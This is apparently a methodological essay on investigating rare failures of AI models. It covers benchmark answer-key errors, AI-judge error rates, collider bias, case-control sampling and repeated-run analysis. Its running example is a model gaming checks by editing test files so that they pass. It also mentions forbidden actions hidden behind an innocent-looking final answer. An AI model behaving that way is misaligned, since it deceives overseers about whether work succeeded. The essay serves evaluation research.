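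In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, confirming 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143, and marking 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% on items where the question or answer changed, and from 33% to 43% on the full set of text questions. This implies that about a quarter of the text questions had changes that affected grading.

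Part of that rise may be circular. Zhai and colleagues used models' attempts as evidence when deciding what to revise, so the revised answer key may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a similar history. A May 2026 note on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

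Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across models after the benchmark was corrected, but the ranking of the models stayed similar. A faulty benchmark can therefore still be useful for comparing models, even if it can't help explain their failures. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the corrected set. If every faulty problem had rejected correct answers, a model of that strength would have failed about half of the old problems, and about three quarters of those failures would have been correct answers marked wrong.

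In programming, the "answer key" is usually a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, and a repair counts as correct only if it passes tests hidden from the model. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems.

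In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

The best model at the time solved 80.9% of the benchmark, leaving about 95 problems unsolved. That is close to the number of flawed problems, 82, but the two groups don't match exactly, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

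OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the number of broken tasks may be higher.

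### Confirming failures by hand

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 160 bookkeeping tasks and graded each answer against an average of 13.7 yes-or-no criteria. To analyse the failures, accounting experts first read low-scoring runs and checked the grades by hand to confirm that the model had erred. This review made up a substantial part of the analysis.

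Benchek and colleagues then sampled 74 low-scoring runs from the three best models and had an AI judge label each one with its main type of failure. Reasoning errors accounted for 79% of Claude Fable 5's failures, 75% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 59% of those of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. None of the 74 came from misusing a tool. The models usually found the right documents and then misapplied them. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money.

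These labels describe where a run failed, but nobody tested whether changing something would have made it succeed. The failures were also common. Even the best model met every criterion in only 9.5% of single attempts, so most of its recorded failures would have been real even if the grading had been careless.

The benchmark also kept the tasks on which three earlier models had scored worst, which tends to retain defective tasks. As a safeguard, independent experts solved 20 of the tasks from scratch. They disagreed with the official answer on one task, for three of its 19 criteria. That is reassuring, but one defective task in 20 is compatible with a true defect rate from 0.1% to 25%.

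### When an AI does the grading

Benchek and colleagues also measured the errors of the AI judge that graded the criteria against the majority vote of three experts. The judge marked 21 of 820 met criteria as unmet (2.6%) and 28 of 867 unmet criteria as met (3.2%).

About half of the criteria in that sample were unmet, so nearly 98% of the failures that the judge recorded were real. If only 0.1% of the criteria had been unmet, less than 4% of the failures recorded by the same judge would have been real. If the judge's errors are independent, a flawless answer graded on 13.7 criteria also has about a 30% chance of being wrongly marked as failing at least one.

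Misconduct is harder to judge. A program can detect that a model changed a test file, but whether the change was misconduct depends on what the user allowed. For example, it may not be misconduct if the model fixed an obvious typing error in a test and told the user. The judge also has to read long transcripts, because a model can take a forbidden action and then give an innocent-looking final answer. The accounting judge saw only the final output, so it couldn't have detected a forbidden action before it.

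Misconduct is usually rare as well, so even an excellent judge's flags are mostly false alarms. Anthropic's search covered 481 million transcripts. At that scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 transcripts without misconduct would raise about 4,800 false alarms. The number of flagged transcripts therefore can't be used as a count of misconduct, and the features they share may be ones that lead the judge to make mistakes.

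### Checking the record

Checking recorded failures takes little work when there are few of them, because the researcher reviews 60 flagged runs rather than 10,000. If a second grader had the accounting judge's error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's, it would keep, on average, 9.7 of the ten real failures and about 1.3 of the 50 false ones. The share of recorded failures that are real would rise from 17% to 88%.

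However, grading answers again with the same wrong key will repeat the same mistakes. To avoid this, someone has to solve the problem without seeing the official answer, as the accounting experts did for their 20 tasks and as researchers did for the mechanics problems discussed later. Models can help find suspicious questions, but if they also decide the answers, any error they share becomes part of the key. Their stated confidence is also a weak indicator of whether a question is faulty. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, models' average confidence rose by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

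For judgements that have no single correct answer, researchers can use blind double coding, in which two or more people label each run without knowing each other's labels or the original grade. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, five engineers judged each task from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw any automated analysis. But every task they received had already failed an automated check, which may have inclined them to find faults.

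Any two of the three accounting experts agreed on 92.8% of criteria on average. Because about half the criteria were met, random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the experts reached, was 0.86.

Raw agreement between reviewers is much less informative when failures are rare. Two reviewers who each flagged a random 0.5% of runs would agree on 99% of all runs, but their kappa would be about zero. Researchers can avoid this problem by mixing the recorded failures with a similar number of successes and hiding the recorded outcomes from reviewers.

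Including successes also helps reveal failures the grader missed. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 public incidents involving AI systems and found that no monitoring had raised an alarm in 53% of them. The sample is small and includes only incidents somebody eventually noticed.

Successes on tests can be misleading in the same way. OpenAI's engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks was that their tests let incomplete repairs pass. On the older benchmark, one problem's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 supplied it anyway, and its written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solution in training, so the success showed little about its ability to repair programs.

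A random audit of successes has to be large. If the researcher checks 100 and finds no hidden failures, they can conclude only that the share is probably below 3%, by the rule of three. Among the stronger model's 10,000 runs, that still allows for nearly 300 missed failures, compared with ten known ones. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. It is more practical to focus on the successes most likely to hide a failure, such as runs where the model opened the test file, and to add a small random sample in case the failures are elsewhere.

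### Doubtful cases

Strict checking can also remove real failures. Vendrow and colleagues deleted every badly written question, and Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the model should have refused or asked for missing information. People often write unclear requests, and a strong model's remaining failures may come mostly from these. Reviewers who discard every run with a vague instruction can't find out whether vague instructions cause failures.

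The remedy is to keep doubtful cases in a separate group. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions with a note on why each was uncertain and what kind of expert could settle it. A researcher can analyse the confirmed failures alone, repeat the analysis with the doubtful ones included, and see whether the conclusion changes. If a suspected cause appears only in the second analysis, it may reflect how the reviewers understood the criterion.

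Many ambiguities can be resolved from context. The agents in OpenAI's audit could read the surrounding code, which often clarified an unclear description and helped them separate such cases from those where essential information was missing. In the programming example, the instruction might be only "make the tests pass", while a comment at the top of the test file forbids changes. A model that edits the file has failed. If nothing forbade the edit, the model violated no stated criterion. The researcher may still decide that the model should have asked first, but must then apply this new criterion to the successful runs as well.

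Researchers can also rerun a doubtful case with an explicit instruction not to edit the tests. If the model still edits them, the new runs are real failures, and researchers can study those instead.

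## What goes wrong when only the failures are examined?

A researcher who examines only failures can mistake a feature common to all runs for a cause of failure. Suppose a review confirms that all ten of the stronger model's recorded failures are real, and nine of them involved long programs. If nine in ten successful runs also involved long programs, the model fails just as often on short ones, and length doesn't explain why these ten runs failed and the others didn't.

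Political scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, points out that such a study shows what the chosen cases have in common, but not whether other cases lack it. Her first example is the belief that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had often studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), all of which tightly controlled their workers. Geddes graded developing countries from 1 to 4 for repression and compared the grades with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Across this wider set, repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

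The same bias can arise even when nobody picks cases by their outcome. Among only the East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. But East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region largely meant choosing fast-growing economies. A researcher who studies only the programs that give the model the most trouble risks the same bias.

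Research on AI agents often reports what failures have in common. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) sorts failed runs on business tasks, such as issuing refunds, and attributes an average of 79.9% of them to tool use. Typically the agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful search, and sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. Without a count of such errors in successful runs, nobody can tell whether the failing agents met more errors or recovered from fewer. The paper presents its labels as diagnostics, not as unique causal explanations.

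### Causes that seem to avoid each other

Comparing the failures only with one another creates a different problem. Suppose a model fails exactly when its input is unusual, a certain internal state is active, or both. Each condition holds in 1% of runs, independently of the other. A million runs would then divide as follows.

| | State active | State inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | 100 (all fail) | 9,900 (all fail) |
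| Ordinary input | 9,900 (all fail) | 980,100 (none fail) |

Across all runs, 1% of inputs are unusual whether or not the state is active, so the correlation between the two conditions is zero. Among the 19,900 failures, the input is unusual in 1% of those with the state active and in all of those without it, because a run without the state fails only if its input is unusual. The correlation among the failures is therefore −0.99.

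An analyst who saw only the failures might conclude that unusual inputs switch the state off, or that the state is the model's reaction to ordinary inputs. They might then make the inputs more varied to suppress the state. The state would be active as often as before, and the extra unusual inputs would cause more failures.

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) described this effect in medicine. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can appear related among hospital patients, because either can bring a person into hospital. Hospital admission is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, and the false association is called collider bias or Berkson's bias. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when severely ill patients and healthcare workers were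 the people most likely to be tested. Among those tested, healthcare workers had fewer severe cases, so their job appeared to protect them.

The pattern does justify treating one cause as less likely once the other has been found. If a failed run turns out to have had an unusual input, the chance that the state was also active falls from about 50% to 1%, because the input already explains the failure. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that people make this kind of adjustment only weakly, while most language models make it more strongly. A human investigator who has found one sufficient cause may therefore suspect the other for too long. But the pattern is not evidence that one condition affects the other.

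Most causes raise the chance of failure without guaranteeing it, and the distortion then depends on how they combine. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give a formula that, for two yes-or-no causes, amounts to

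odds ratio among failures = odds ratio among all runs × (r<sub>11</sub> × r<sub>00</sub>) / (r<sub>10</sub> × r<sub>01</sub>)

where r<sub>11</sub> is the failure rate with both causes present, r<sub>00</sub> the rate with neither, and r<sub>10</sub> and r<sub>01</sub> the rates with only one.

Suppose two causes are unrelated, and the failure rate is 0.1% with neither and 1% with either one alone. If both together raise it to 10%, their effects multiply and the failures show no false association. If both together raise it to only 1.9%, the causes will have an odds ratio of 0.19 among the failures and appear negatively associated. If both together raise it to 50%, the odds ratio will be 5 and they will appear positively associated. A researcher who knows from the full record that the causes are unrelated can use the formula in reverse to learn from the failures how their effects combine.

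### Adding successful runs

The researcher also needs successful runs to compare with the failures, but a sample of them is enough. In a case-control study, medical researchers collect the available cases of a disease and a sample of controls (people without it), then compare how common a suspected cause is in each group. *Biostatistics* describes a study of diabetes and cataracts. Of 607 patients with cataracts, 55 had diabetes, compared with 84 of 2,011 people without cataracts. The odds of having diabetes were about 2.3 times as high among the cataract patients.

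Suppose the researcher suspects that the stronger model edits tests when the prompt mentions a deadline. The prompt mentions one in six of the ten failures and in 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen successes.

| | Deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6 | 4 |
| Successes | 200 | 800 |

The odds of a deadline are 6/4, or 1.5, among the failures and 200/800, or 0.25, among the successes. The odds ratio is 6.

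The researcher decided how many successes to include, so the share of failures in this table doesn't estimate the failure rate. The odds ratio is still valid, because the 200 and the 800 are each about a tenth of the successes in their group. When failures are rare, the odds ratio also nearly equals the ratio of the two failure rates. In the full 10,000 runs, the model would have failed about 0.30% of the time with a deadline and 0.05% without one.

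To find the uncertainty, label the four counts a, b, c and d. The variance of the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

For this table, the variance is 1/6 + 1/4 + 1/200 + 1/800, or about 0.42. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate on the logarithmic scale, which gives a range of about 1.7 to 21. The two terms for the failures make up more than 98% of the variance, so adding successes barely narrows the interval. The next table keeps the deadline's share at 60% of failures and 20% of successes.

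| Failures | Successes | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 to 44 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.4 to 25 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.7 to 21 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 1.7 to 21 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.4 to 15 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.9 to 9.2 |

Ten more failures would narrow the interval far more than any number of extra successes. The formula is rough for counts as small as four. An exact calculation that treats the 20% figure for successes as known gives a range of 1.4 to 29. Both intervals are valid only if the researcher suspected deadlines in advance.

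### Where the successes come from

Controls are meant to show how common the suspected cause is in the population that produced the cases, according to *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias*. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) describes a study that would fail to do this because it compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients differ from the general public because they sought medical care, found the right specialist and took the right tests, so anything linked to those habits would look like a cause of cancer. One solution is to choose controls who took the same test and were healthy, though the results then apply only to health-conscious people with similar symptoms.

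The same thing would happen if the researcher's failures came from users' complaints and the successes from the developer's own evaluations. Anything typical of users who complain, such as working on large commercial programs, would seem to cause failures. A better comparison group would be complaints in which the model turned out not to have changed the tests.

### Several features at once

Logistic regression estimates the effects of several features together. It models the natural logarithm of the odds of failure as

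β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

where each x is 1 if the run has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The odds ratio for the first feature, with the others held fixed, is e raised to the power β<sub>1</sub>.

King and Zeng studied how to use this method when events are rare. Their main example was war, which occurred in only 1,042 (0.34%) of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries. King and Zeng showed that researchers can keep every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs with little loss of precision. This can cut the cost of collecting data by about 99%, and researchers can spend the savings on measuring each case better. If non-events cost anything to collect, King and Zeng recommend stopping at roughly two to five times as many non-events as events. For rare failures, this advice suits measurements that take a lot of work,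 such as an expert's reading of each transcript. Screening thousands of internal features requires more successes, because some features can match the failures by chance.

Sampling the successes leaves β<sub>1</sub> valid but makes β<sub>0</sub> too high. King and Zeng correct it by subtracting

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

where τ is the true failure rate and ȳ is the share of failures in the sample. In the deadline example, τ is 0.001 and ȳ is 10/1,010, so the correction is 2.3. Before the correction, the model would estimate failure rates of 2.9% with a deadline and 0.5% without. Afterwards it gives the right figures of 0.30% and 0.05%.

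King and Zeng also showed that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. A sample with thousands of successes and a handful of failures shows the range of values among the successes well, but probably misses the extremes among the failures. The boundary that best separates the two groups therefore lands too close to the failures. In a simplified case, their approximation puts the error in the intercept, β<sub>0</sub>, at about −1/(2F), where F is the number of failures. With ten failures, the estimated failure rate would be about 5% too low, which hardly matters when chance alone could halve or double the estimate. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explains that the bias comes from the small number of events, not their rarity.

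If all ten failures mention a deadline, the table contains a zero and the odds ratio is infinite. Ordinary logistic regression then has no best value for β<sub>1</sub>, and the software keeps raising it. Penalised estimation solves this by counting extreme coefficients against the fit. King and Zeng note that a version devised by the statistician David Firth gives a finite estimate even in these cases, and otherwise gives results close to those of their own correction.

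For a single yes-or-no feature, Firth's method is equivalent to adding half a run to each of the four counts. When all ten failures and 200 of 1,000 successes mention a deadline, the odds ratio becomes (10.5/0.5) / (200.5/800.5), or about 84. This estimate depends heavily on the half-run added to the empty count, failures that don't mention a deadline. If the true odds ratio were 9, there would still be about a 2.5% chance that all ten failures mention a deadline, so the data rule out only values below about 9.

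### Matched comparisons

Deadlines might be common among the failures only because they tend to appear alongside something else that causes the failures. Suppose prompts about long programs mention deadlines more often, and the same runs divide like this.

| Programs | Failures with a deadline | Successes with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 of 8 | 180 of 240 |
| Short | 0 of 2 | 20 of 760 |
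| All | 6 of 10 | 200 of 1,000 |

Among long programs, 75% of both failures and successes mention a deadline. To combine such groups, Mantel and Haenszel (1959), in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease*, calculate

Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

where a, b, c and d are the four counts within a group, n is their total, and the sums run over the groups. The result here is 0.97. The odds ratio of 6 came from the length of the programs, and the deadlines made no visible difference.

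*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were longer than their successful ones. For two of the agents, the difference ranged from 12.6% to 82.5%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. But hard tasks both lengthen runs and make them fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 9,374 runs and found that, on equally difficult tasks, the longer runs were the more successful ones. A developer who ignored task difficulty might conclude that agents fail by going on too long and cut them off sooner, which might cause more failures.

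The closest match for a failed run is a successful run by the same model on the same input. This removes every difference between inputs, including ones nobody thought to measure. The runs can then differ only in what happened during them, such as the model's random choice of words or a slow response from a tool. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that tells a language model to look for the earliest decision at which a successful and a failed run diverged. That decision is a good candidate for a cause, but two runs of the same prompt usually also differ in many harmless ways.

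Comparing failures with successes on the same input also hides any cause that lies in the input. If the prompt mentions a deadline, it does so in both the failed and the successful runs, so the comparison can't show whether the deadline matters. To find out, the researcher has to change the prompt.

Matched pairs also need a different analysis. When each failure is matched with one success, only the pairs in which exactly one of the two has the feature are informative. The odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the failure has the feature divided by the number in which only the success has it. If only the failure has it in five of ten pairs and only the success has it in one, the odds ratio is 5. But a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance 22% of the time.

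Some studies compare a failed run with a different model's successful run on the same task. *AgentFixer* (2026) used 13 tasks that at least one of three models had solved and at least one had failed, which gave 26 pairs of runs. An AI judge examined either the failed run alone or both runs together. In two cases that the paper discusses, the judge described the failure very generally and missed the underlying problem when it examined only the failed run. A successful run helps show what should have happened, but two models differ in many ways, so a difference between their runs isn't necessarily the cause of the failure.

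Researchers can also match on too much. Suppose the model opens the test file in 10% of runs with a vague instruction and 1% with a clear one. Once the file is open, the model edits it 5% of the time under either instruction. The vague wording therefore raises the failure rate tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%. But if the researcher compares failures only with successes in which the model also opened the file, the failure rate is 5% under both instructions and the wording appears to have no effect. The wording causes failures by making the model more likely to open the file, so matching on that step hides the effect. It can also create a false association between unrelated causes of opening the file, because their shared effect is a collider. A safe rule is to match only on things that were fixed before the suspected cause could act.

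### Preventing one failure and lowering the failure rate

Suppose further experiments show that deadlines really do cause failures, and that the failure rates of 0.30% and 0.05% are correct. The chance that a particular failure with a deadline would not have happened without it is called the probability of necessity. If a deadline never prevents a failure and nothing else explains the association, this probability is

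1 − (failure rate without the cause) / (failure rate with it)

which is 1 − 0.05/0.30, or 83%. About five of the six failures with a deadline would therefore not have happened without it, although the data don't show which five. Removing deadlines from every prompt would halve the overall failure rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%.

A cause can fully explain one failure but hardly affect the overall failure rate. If a model edits the tests in one run in 1,000, and a damaged file always makes it do so but occurs in only one run in 100,000, removing that file would prevent only 1% of the failures.

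Conversely, comparing failures with successes can't detect a cause that is present in every run. The model can edit the tests only if it has permission to write to them. If it always has this permission, a case-control study finds no association between the permission and failure, even though taking it away would prevent every failure. The comparison can still show why some runs failed and others didn't, but the cause it misses may be the easiest one to remove.

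### Testing a chain of events

People usually explain a failure as a chain of events: the repair didn't work, so the model looked at the tests, so it changed them. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, propose a way to score such explanations. The researcher lists events that either happened or didn't, and draws arrows to show which events influence which. Some events are root causes, which the explanation doesn't account for. All the others should be reasonably likely once the events leading to them have happened. The explanation score is

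1 − log P(failure | do(root causes)) / log P(failure)

where "do" means that someone makes the root causes happen instead of waiting for them to occur. The score is 1 if the root causes make the failure certain, 0 if they make no difference, and negative if they make it less likely. A stricter pathway score replaces the probability of the failure in the numerator with the probability that every event in the chain happens.

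Suppose the stronger model's repair fails in 5% of runs, and the model edits the tests in 2% of those runs and in no others. If nothing else, such as a difficult program, causes both the failed repair and the editing, then the explanation "it edited the tests because its repair failed" scores 1 − log 0.02 / log 0.001, or 0.43. The explanation is incomplete because the model usually leaves the tests alone after a failed repair, even though it is 20 times as likely to edit them then as in an average run.

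Because the score uses logarithms, a cause of a very rare event can score high even if it seldom produces that event. A cause that raises the chance of a failure from one in a trillion to 1% scores 0.83, although 99% of runs with that cause succeed. A cause with a low score can still be important. Deadlines score only 0.16 in the earlier example, yet 83% of the failures with a deadline depended on it. Haghighat and Janzing prove that the probability of necessity is at least 1 − P(failure)<sup>score</sup>, which gives a lower bound of about 67% for deadlines.

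They also propose a test. Multiply the probabilities of all the links in the chain, and let c be minus the natural logarithm of the product. If m events other than the root causes all arose in the normal way, the chance of a value of c at least this large is no more than

e<sup>−c</sup> × (1 + c + c²/2! + … + c<sup>m−1</sup>/(m−1)!)

If this number is very small, at least one link probably didn't work as the explanation says.

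To illustrate the score, Haghighat and Janzing asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain how an imaginary American became homeless long-term. In its story, a man develops schizophrenia, loses several jobs, is evicted, has no family to help him, and ends up on the street. In separate conversations, the same model estimated the probabilities of the four links at 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the general probability of long-term homelessness at 0.0005. The pathway score was only 0.29. The third link was the weakest because being evicted doesn't explain why a man has no family support. His illness might explain it, but the chain had no arrow from the illness to the lack of support.

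The test is less sensitive than the score. For these four links, the test gives a bound of 0.21, so it would not reject the chain at the usual threshold of 0.05. A longer chain has more steps that could be implausible.

The method depends on having the right diagram. Haghighat and Janzing stress that a high score doesn't show that the arrows are correct or that the estimated probabilities are the true effects of intervening. The test assumes monotonicity, meaning that a more extreme cause never makes an extreme effect less likely. Reducing everything to yes-or-no events can also discard information. If a model edits tests only under moderate time pressure, "the deadline was tight" would be the wrong event to put in the chain.

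Selecting runs because they failed causes trouble here as well. In the programming example, the only link, from the failed repair to the edit, has a probability of 0.02, so the test would reject the idea that the edit followed from the repair in the normal way. But about 500 of the 10,000 runs contain a failed repair, and at 2% the model should edit the tests in about ten of them. The normal process would therefore produce about ten failures, and each looks abnormal only because the researcher picked it out afterwards. Haghighat and Janzing acknowledge that an event chosen for its rarity need not come from any change in the system and may have several root causes. If an outcome is the sum of many influences that each follow a bell curve, extreme values usually occur because many of the influences are somewhat high at once, and no single one accounts for the failure.

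## Do rare failures come from particular inputs or from chance?

A model with a 0.1% failure rate might fail every time on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, or it might have a 0.1% chance of failing on each prompt. If researchers run 10,000 different prompts once each, they will see about ten failures in either case, so they can't tell from the count which kind of model they have.

Running a failed prompt another 100 times will show whether the failure came from the prompt or from chance. A model that always fails on that prompt will fail all 100 times. A model that fails at random in one of every 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of not failing at all, and less than a 0.5% chance of failing more than once. Researchers have to leave the original failure out of this count, because they chose the prompt for having failed. Repeating all ten failed prompts 100 times each takes 1,000 runs,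 compared with the 10,000 it took to find them.

The result determines what the researcher should investigate. With the consistent model, the researcher has to find what this prompt contains that the other 999 don't. The failure is easy to reproduce, so the researcher can reword or shorten the prompt until the model stops failing. With the erratic model, nothing about the prompt explains the failure. The researcher has to find out why one run went differently from hundreds of others that started from the same prompt, and getting a second failure on that prompt takes about 1,000 more runs.

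Real models fall somewhere between the two. If p(x) is the probability of failure on prompt x, the chance that a failed prompt fails again is

E[p(x)²] / E[p(x)]

because a prompt turns up among the failures in proportion to p(x), and then fails again with probability p(x). This is 100% for the consistent model and 0.1% for the erratic one. Rerunning each failed prompt just once already gives a rough estimate. Running every prompt only once gives none, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who do so may credit the wording of a prompt with differences that came from chance.

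### What repetition reveals

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. One of them, Gemma 3n E4B, responded unsafely in 0.63% of runs, whether each prompt was run five times or 150 times. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 84 with five runs to 290 with 150.

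Those numbers show that Gemma's failures depended on both the prompt and chance. If Gemma had a 0.63% chance of failing on every prompt, about 3,500 prompts would have failed at least once in 150 runs. If it always failed on certain prompts and never on others, about 36 would have failed, regardless of the number of runs. In the five-run test, the 84 prompts that failed did so about 2.1 times each. For each failure, the other four runs of the same prompt therefore included at least 1.1 more failures on average, which is a repeat rate of at least 28%. That is more than 40 times the overall rate, but well below 100%.

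Some of this consistency may come from the grading. An automated judge labelled the responses and agreed with a human rater on only 80% of a sample of 200. If the judge mislabels a certain kind of refusal, it will probably make the same error on most runs of the prompts that produce such refusals.

The failure-prone prompts also resembled one another. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the five-run results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Gemma, 7.1% of the prompts in the riskiest tenth failed in the longer test, compared with 3.8% of all the ranked prompts. For the other model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 40.8% and 16.0%.

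A prompt that seems never to fail may not have been run enough times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random in proportion to their probability, it gave at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs to 74% of the requests. Angell and colleagues also found that innocuous rewording could change a request's failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A prompt's phrasing may therefore cause a failure even when its subject seems the obvious cause.

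The amount of chance depends on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks a less likely word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so repeated runs come out much the same. Almost every failure then looks consistent, even one that occurred when two words were almost equally likely. Some failures remain at zero. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at that temperature in its first set of tests. To learn how repeatable a failure is in practice, researchers have to repeat the prompt at the temperature that users get.

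### Arithmetic problems that models almost always solve

The best evidence that rare failures depend on the input comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. ("Five nines" means succeeding 99.999% of the time.) They turned nine school arithmetic problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template about 100,000 ways. They ran three small models on every version and checked which values the failures had in common. In each case they highlight, most of the failures shared a single value.

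| Model | Value | Share of prompts | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One cup of water | 6.7% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The fraction 2/7 | 3.2% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A field of 35 units | 11.1% | 81% |

The mistakes were recognisable. One problem gave the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water as 15 to 1 and asked how many of the 736 teaspoons and cups were teaspoons of sugar. Qwen converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for, and answered 360 instead of 690. Gpt-oss calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

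Kim and colleagues conclude that failures are systematic, not random. But they had the model answer each prompt several times and recorded a failure only if the most common answer was wrong or tied. This majority voting removes most chance failures. If a model's wrong answers to a prompt always agree, a vote over 16 runs produces a failure only 0.006% of the time when the model is wrong in 10% of single runs, but 86% of the time when it is wrong in 60% of them.

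Gemini's results on the field problem show how much this matters. The problem multiplies the size of a field by the number of fruits per unit of land. With 16 votes, Gemini failed on 0.095% of prompts, and nearly all of those failures involved one size and one density, in the multiplication 35 × 43. That pair of numbers appears in one prompt in 540, so Gemini failed on about half of the prompts that contained it, which is close to the consistent model. With four votes, however, it failed on 0.87% of prompts. Even if it had failed on every prompt with 35 × 43, those would have made up at most 21% of the failures. The same model on the same problem looks systematic or scattered depending on the number of votes. (Ties are more common with four votes, which explains part of the difference.)

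A value that most failures share may also be far from enough to cause a failure on its own. With 16 votes, Qwen failed on 0.020% of the sugar problems. Even if all of those failures had involved one cup of water, Qwen would still have answered 99.7% of the one-cup problems correctly. Other numbers in the problem, or chance, must also affect whether Qwen fails.

Kim and colleagues could study only the pairs of model and template that failed often enough. Ten of the 27 pairs produced no failures with eight votes. Nine of these, all with gpt-oss or Gemini, dropped out of the analysis, while the tenth, with Qwen, stayed in because it had failed with four votes. The study therefore can't show whether failures are systematic where the models are most reliable. Kim and colleagues expect that more runs would reveal patterns there. They acknowledge that their method may work less well without voting,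 because failures are harder to trace to particular inputs.

In one of the paper's examples, the numbers made an error likely, but whether Qwen made one on a given attempt depended on chance. In the problem, a dolphin is 1,276 feet long, and eleven remoras, each 348 inches long, are attached to it. Qwen had to calculate the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the dolphin's. The correct answer is 25, which Qwen gave in three of the eight attempts that the paper prints. In the others, it approximated the division and gave slightly wrong percentages, such as 24.75 and 24.7.

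### Errors that differ from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They split a model's error on each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias comes from giving the same wrong answer every time, and variance from giving different answers on different runs. The main measure, error incoherence, is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error.

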